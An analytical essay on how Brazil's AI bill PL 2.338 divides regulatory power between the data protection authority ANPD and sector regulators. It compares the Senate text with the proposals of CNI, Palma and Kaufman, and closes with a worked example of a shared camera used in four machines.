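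The ANPD wanted to replace the residual competence with a general power to regulate every sector after consulting the sector's own regulator, because it thought the line between "full" and partial powers would be hard to draw. The residual competence that CNI's plan would curb is therefore much less than the ANPD requested. Several senators later tried to delete it for the opposite reason, to limit the ANPD's power. The Senate also rejected the monopoly on penalties.

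### Support for the Senate's design

CGI.br, the committee of government, business and civil society representatives that steers Brazil's internet policy, welcomes the decentralised design and the choice of the ANPD as coordinator. In a 2026 technical note, it asks for changes that would give regulators more to do. Like Data Privacy Brasil, it wants to require companies to assess a system's risk before launch. It would also delete article 77, which leaves AI that affects freedom of expression, such as content moderation, to separate legislation. CGI.br has offered to join the regulatory system, so it has some stake in a design with many members.

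The administrative lawyer Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma wrote the most detailed defence of the Senate's model, in a legal opinion requested by Data Privacy Brasil. In *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, Palma (2025) rejects a "super agency" for reasons close to CNI's. AI helps to monitor dams, read medical tests and control motorway traffic, and she argues that no single body could have the knowledge or the budget to regulate all these uses. She adds that a single agency would run a considerable risk of capture by the companies it regulated.

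She disagrees with CNI about what the centre should do instead. She thinks a network of specialist regulators needs an authority that can set binding minimum standards for all of them, as the Senate text allows the ANPD to do.

Palma finds that "residual regulator" is not an established term in Brazilian public law and suggests leaving the term out of the bill, but she sees no legal obstacle to the function. She also gives a good practical reason for having it, since without it a government could free an industry from AI rules simply by abolishing that industry's regulator.

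### Closer to CNI, or beyond it

The Coalizão pela Inovação & Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial, a group of software, internet and commerce associations, argued for sector regulators in an open letter of 7 November 2023, *A regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. CNI did not sign it. The coalition pointed out that ANAC, the civil aviation agency, had issued 4,098 resolutions and ordinances between 2006 and 2023, and asked whether any body could be better placed to oversee AI in aviation. It accepted central principles and guidelines, but did not want each sector to wait for a central agency to work out the details.

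The letter opposed Pacheco's single authority, and the Senate text has since given this work to sector authorities. ANAC's output shows long experience of making aviation rules, but not that its staff can evaluate an AI system. The argument also does not apply to activities that have no regulator like ANAC.

Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Catholic University of São Paulo, would go further than CNI and have no permanent coordinator. The SIA's members would elect a coordinator from among themselves for two-year terms, and the SIA would only harmonise sector rules and share good practice. She objects to the ANPD mainly because its expertise is in personal data, which she says most AI applications do not involve.

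Kaufman lists 13 sector regulators, including the Central Bank and the water and cinema agencies. Rotating the coordinating role among them would stop any one from dominating, but the system could lose much of its experience every two years. A cinema regulator would also be an odd choice to coordinate AI policy for hospitals and banks.

The Chamber's hearings in 2025 did not settle any of this. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, list the choice between a new regulator and a stronger ANPD and Anatel among the questions still open. By their count, two-thirds of the speakers at the hearing where CNI presented its plan came from the private sector and the rest from government, with none from civil society or academia.

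### Should the centre make binding rules?

Under CNI's 2025 plan, the centre would only coordinate the other regulators, while the ANPD and Palma both think it must be able to bind them. The SIA does not exist yet, so the evidence is mostly about what could go wrong.

The competition regulator, CADE, warned in *PL 2338* (2024) that regulators acting in isolation could issue contradictory orders. It proposed that they share information and investigate jointly. The Senate text provides for joint investigations in almost the same words (art. 51), which helps CNI's case because it deals with some conflicts without a stronger centre. But CADE's draft required every regulator involved to agree to an investigation, so this kind of cooperation works least well when regulators disagree and companies most need an answer.

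Binding rules carry their own risk, because the bill leaves "general rules" undefined. To stop the ANPD from taking over subjects that belong to sector authorities, Palma would limit its open-ended power under article 46 to four areas:

- matters that a law specifically assigns to it;
- the way people exercise their rights under the AI law;
- safeguards against systemic risks and emergencies;
- coordination of the SIA.

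She also interprets the duty to make some rules "in collaboration with" sector authorities as letting those authorities comment on the rules but not veto them. If she is right, the duty would protect them less than CNI might hope.

Article 16 strengthens the position of sector authorities by letting them deal with the technical and specific aspects of AI in their own markets "em caráter prevalente", meaning that their view prevails. It also has them list the high-risk uses in those markets. This partly meets CNI's demand on sector rules, but it is hard to reconcile with the duty to follow the ANPD's general rules (art. 48). For example, if the ANPD set a minimum accuracy for all high-risk systems, Anvisa could cite article 16 to set a different one for diagnostic software, and the ANPD could cite article 48 to stop it.

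Congress could settle most of this by defining general rules in the law, and Palma's list is a good place to start. People would have the same rights in every industry, while specialists would still set technical standards. CNI would lose little, since its argument from expertise was never strong on matters such as how a person asks for an explanation. The ANPD would lose more, because its 2024 proposal left open which subjects its general rules would cover.

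### Does data protection expertise fit AI?

Kaufman gives no figures for her claim that most AI applications involve no personal data, but it is plausible, especially in industry. For example, a system that predicts when a pump will fail can do so using data about the pump, without any personal data.

However, the bill's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, most of which use personal data. Gomes's April 2024 draft, which the ANPD reproduced in its comments, listed 14 high-risk uses. By a rough count, 12 of them would normally require data about identifiable people, including hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, medical diagnosis and border control. The other two are autonomous vehicles, which also film pedestrians, and safety devices for critical infrastructure. The Senate's final list may differ somewhat, but most of the uses on it probably still require personal data.

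So Kaufman could be right about AI as a whole, and the ANPD could still be a sensible choice for the part that the bill regulates most closely. But it would need more than data protection expertise. Diagnostic software can keep patients' records safe and still miss tumours, and experience with privacy cases is little help in deciding what rate of missed tumours is acceptable.

The ANPD's experience across industries is a better argument for its role as coordinator than the overlap between AI and personal data. Kaufman's objection is stronger against the residual competence, which could leave the ANPD to judge whether a factory robot is safe. The public database of high-risk systems (art. 44) would eventually make it possible to count those that use personal data, but only after Congress had chosen the coordinator.

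### Who covers activities without a regulator?

Much of manufacturing may fall into this group. The Senate text would leave it to the ANPD, as the ANPD's own proposal would have done. CNI's principle of speciality does not identify a particular body for it. Kaufman would turn ministries into regulators, including those for industry, agriculture and labour, if they were trained first.

Part of Kaufman's plan might be possible without changing the bill. As Palma quotes it, the Senate text defines sector authorities as federal executive bodies responsible for regulating specific sectors, which could include ministries as well as agencies. The President's decree could name the Ministry of Industry as the authority for factories, if the ministry's existing legal powers covered that role.

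CNI might prefer a ministry that knows manufacturing to a data protection agency. But the President can dismiss ministers at any time, and a ministry responsible for promoting industry would also have to penalise companies that break the rules. The ANPD asked for fixed terms and freedom from hierarchical control to avoid that kind of pressure.

The Senate's answer would extend the residual competence even to activities that do not exist yet, and Palma fears that some activities would be regulated in law but not in practice. She suggests that the ANPD help other bodies become sector authorities. This would suit CNI well because it would reduce the ANPD's share of the work over time.

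Much of this will depend on the decree, and Congress could require the government to publish it before companies' duties begin. CNI could also name the body it wants to regulate AI in an ordinary factory, because its plan is currently least complete for its own members.

### Who has the staff and money?

In 2024 Aires doubted whether a central authority would have enough people, and that doubt is still reasonable. The ANPD is only now preparing its first public recruitment exam, with 50 immediate vacancies and tests in 2027 (Gullino, 2026, *ANPD confirma banca do seu primeiro concurso, com 50 vagas imediatas*). Even if all 50 recruits worked on AI, they would be spread thinly across the areas covered by the authority's residual competence.

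Pay is another difficulty. The ANPD has just let candidates from outside the civil service apply to lead its security incidents unit, which investigates data breaches. Queiroz (2026), in *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados*, puts the salary for an outsider at R$14,419.69 a month, about half the private-sector benchmark for an information security manager. AI specialists may be just as hard to attract.

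To prepare, the agency's innovation laboratory is setting up an AI centre to build infrastructure and train staff, according to *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* (Lobato, 2026). But the agency must divide its attention between AI and its other work. In September 2026 it opened a consultation on its regulatory agenda for 2027 and 2028, which also covers the protection of children, biometrics and people's rights over their data (ANPD, 2026).

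Sector agencies are not necessarily better equipped to regulate AI. Palma says shortages of staff and money have left inspection in Brazil weaker than it should be. She considers Anatel fully capable of regulating AI, but expects other regulators to need time to build that capacity. She also cites a survey by FGV Direito Rio, a law school, which found that federal agencies issued 50.1% of their rules without first analysing the regulatory impact. Some of those rules may not have needed an analysis, but the figure is a reason not to assume that established agencies always regulate carefully.

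A useful comparison of the ANPD with Anvisa or ANAC would need each regulator's total staff and budget, which vacancies and salaries do not show. It would also need the number of people at each who can evaluate an AI system, and an estimate of how many high-risk systems each would oversee. Congress could ask every likely member of the SIA for these numbers before it votes. If they showed that the ANPD was short of capacity, Congress could increase its funding or narrow its residual competence, but moving the work to an equally stretched ministry would not help.

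### One technology in four machines

CNI's 2025 slides, *Considerações Competitividade e Ecossistema*, show similar technology in very different settings. They pair drowsy-driver detection with mining trucks, driver assistance in cars with automated factory vehicles, and a weed-control robot with a lorry narrowly missing a child. The slides conclude that such technologies cut across sectors, but do not identify who would regulate each machine.

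The table does so for four of them. It is an independent reading of the bill and the rival proposals, and neither CNI nor the ANPD has endorsed it. The answers in the first two columns depend on which sector authorities the decree names and what their existing powers cover.

| Machine | Senate text | CNI's 2025 plan | Strong centre, as the ANPD proposed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining truck | Probably the mining agency (ANM), under the ANPD's general rules | Probably ANM, whose rules could prevail | ANPD, after hearing ANM |
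| Car | A traffic authority if the decree names one, otherwise the ANPD | Probably a traffic authority | ANPD, after hearing any traffic regulator |
| Factory vehicle | ANPD, unless a ministry counts as the sector authority | Unclear: perhaps the labour or industry ministry | ANPD |
| Farm robot | Ministry of Agriculture if the decree names it, otherwise the ANPD | Probably the Ministry of Agriculture | ANPD, after hearing any farm regulator |

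Whichever plan Congress chose, the ANPD would also have a role in regulating some of these machines under the data protection law, because they collect personal data. A camera that watches a truck driver's face for signs of sleep does this, while a weeding robot in an empty field usually does not.

Suppose one supplier sells the same camera for all four machines, and the camera often fails to recognise a crouching person. A mechanic is hurt at a mine, a child on a road, a packer in a warehouse and a labourer on a farm. If all four systems counted as high-risk, the reports could go to four different authorities under the Senate text, and each would see only one accident. The same could happen under CNI's plan, and the reports might not even follow a common format. A strong central regulator would receive all four reports and have the best chance of tracing the accidents to the camera.

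The ANPD would be worse placed to decide how well the camera must work in each setting. Mines are dusty and cars move fast, while a slow robot in a field without people may need only a simple test. The mining agency is more likely than the ANPD to know how dust affects a lens. The same camera can be dangerous in one place and almost harmless in another, which is the best support the example gives for CNI's view that the law should focus on high-risk uses and not on the technology itself.

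But the more sectors a technology is used in, the stronger the case for common rules on the parts that stay the same. All four machines need a record of how the supplier tested the camera, and all four regulators need to know when it fails. If each sector could override the common rules, the supplier might have to prove the same thing four times, which is the kind of duplication CNI complains about. It would be better for every regulator to accept one certificate for the camera and add tests for the mine, the road, the factory and the farm. Article 34 already lets the ANPD and the sector authorities accredit bodies that could issue this certificate, but they would still have to agree to recognise each other's certificates, or the ANPD would have to require it.
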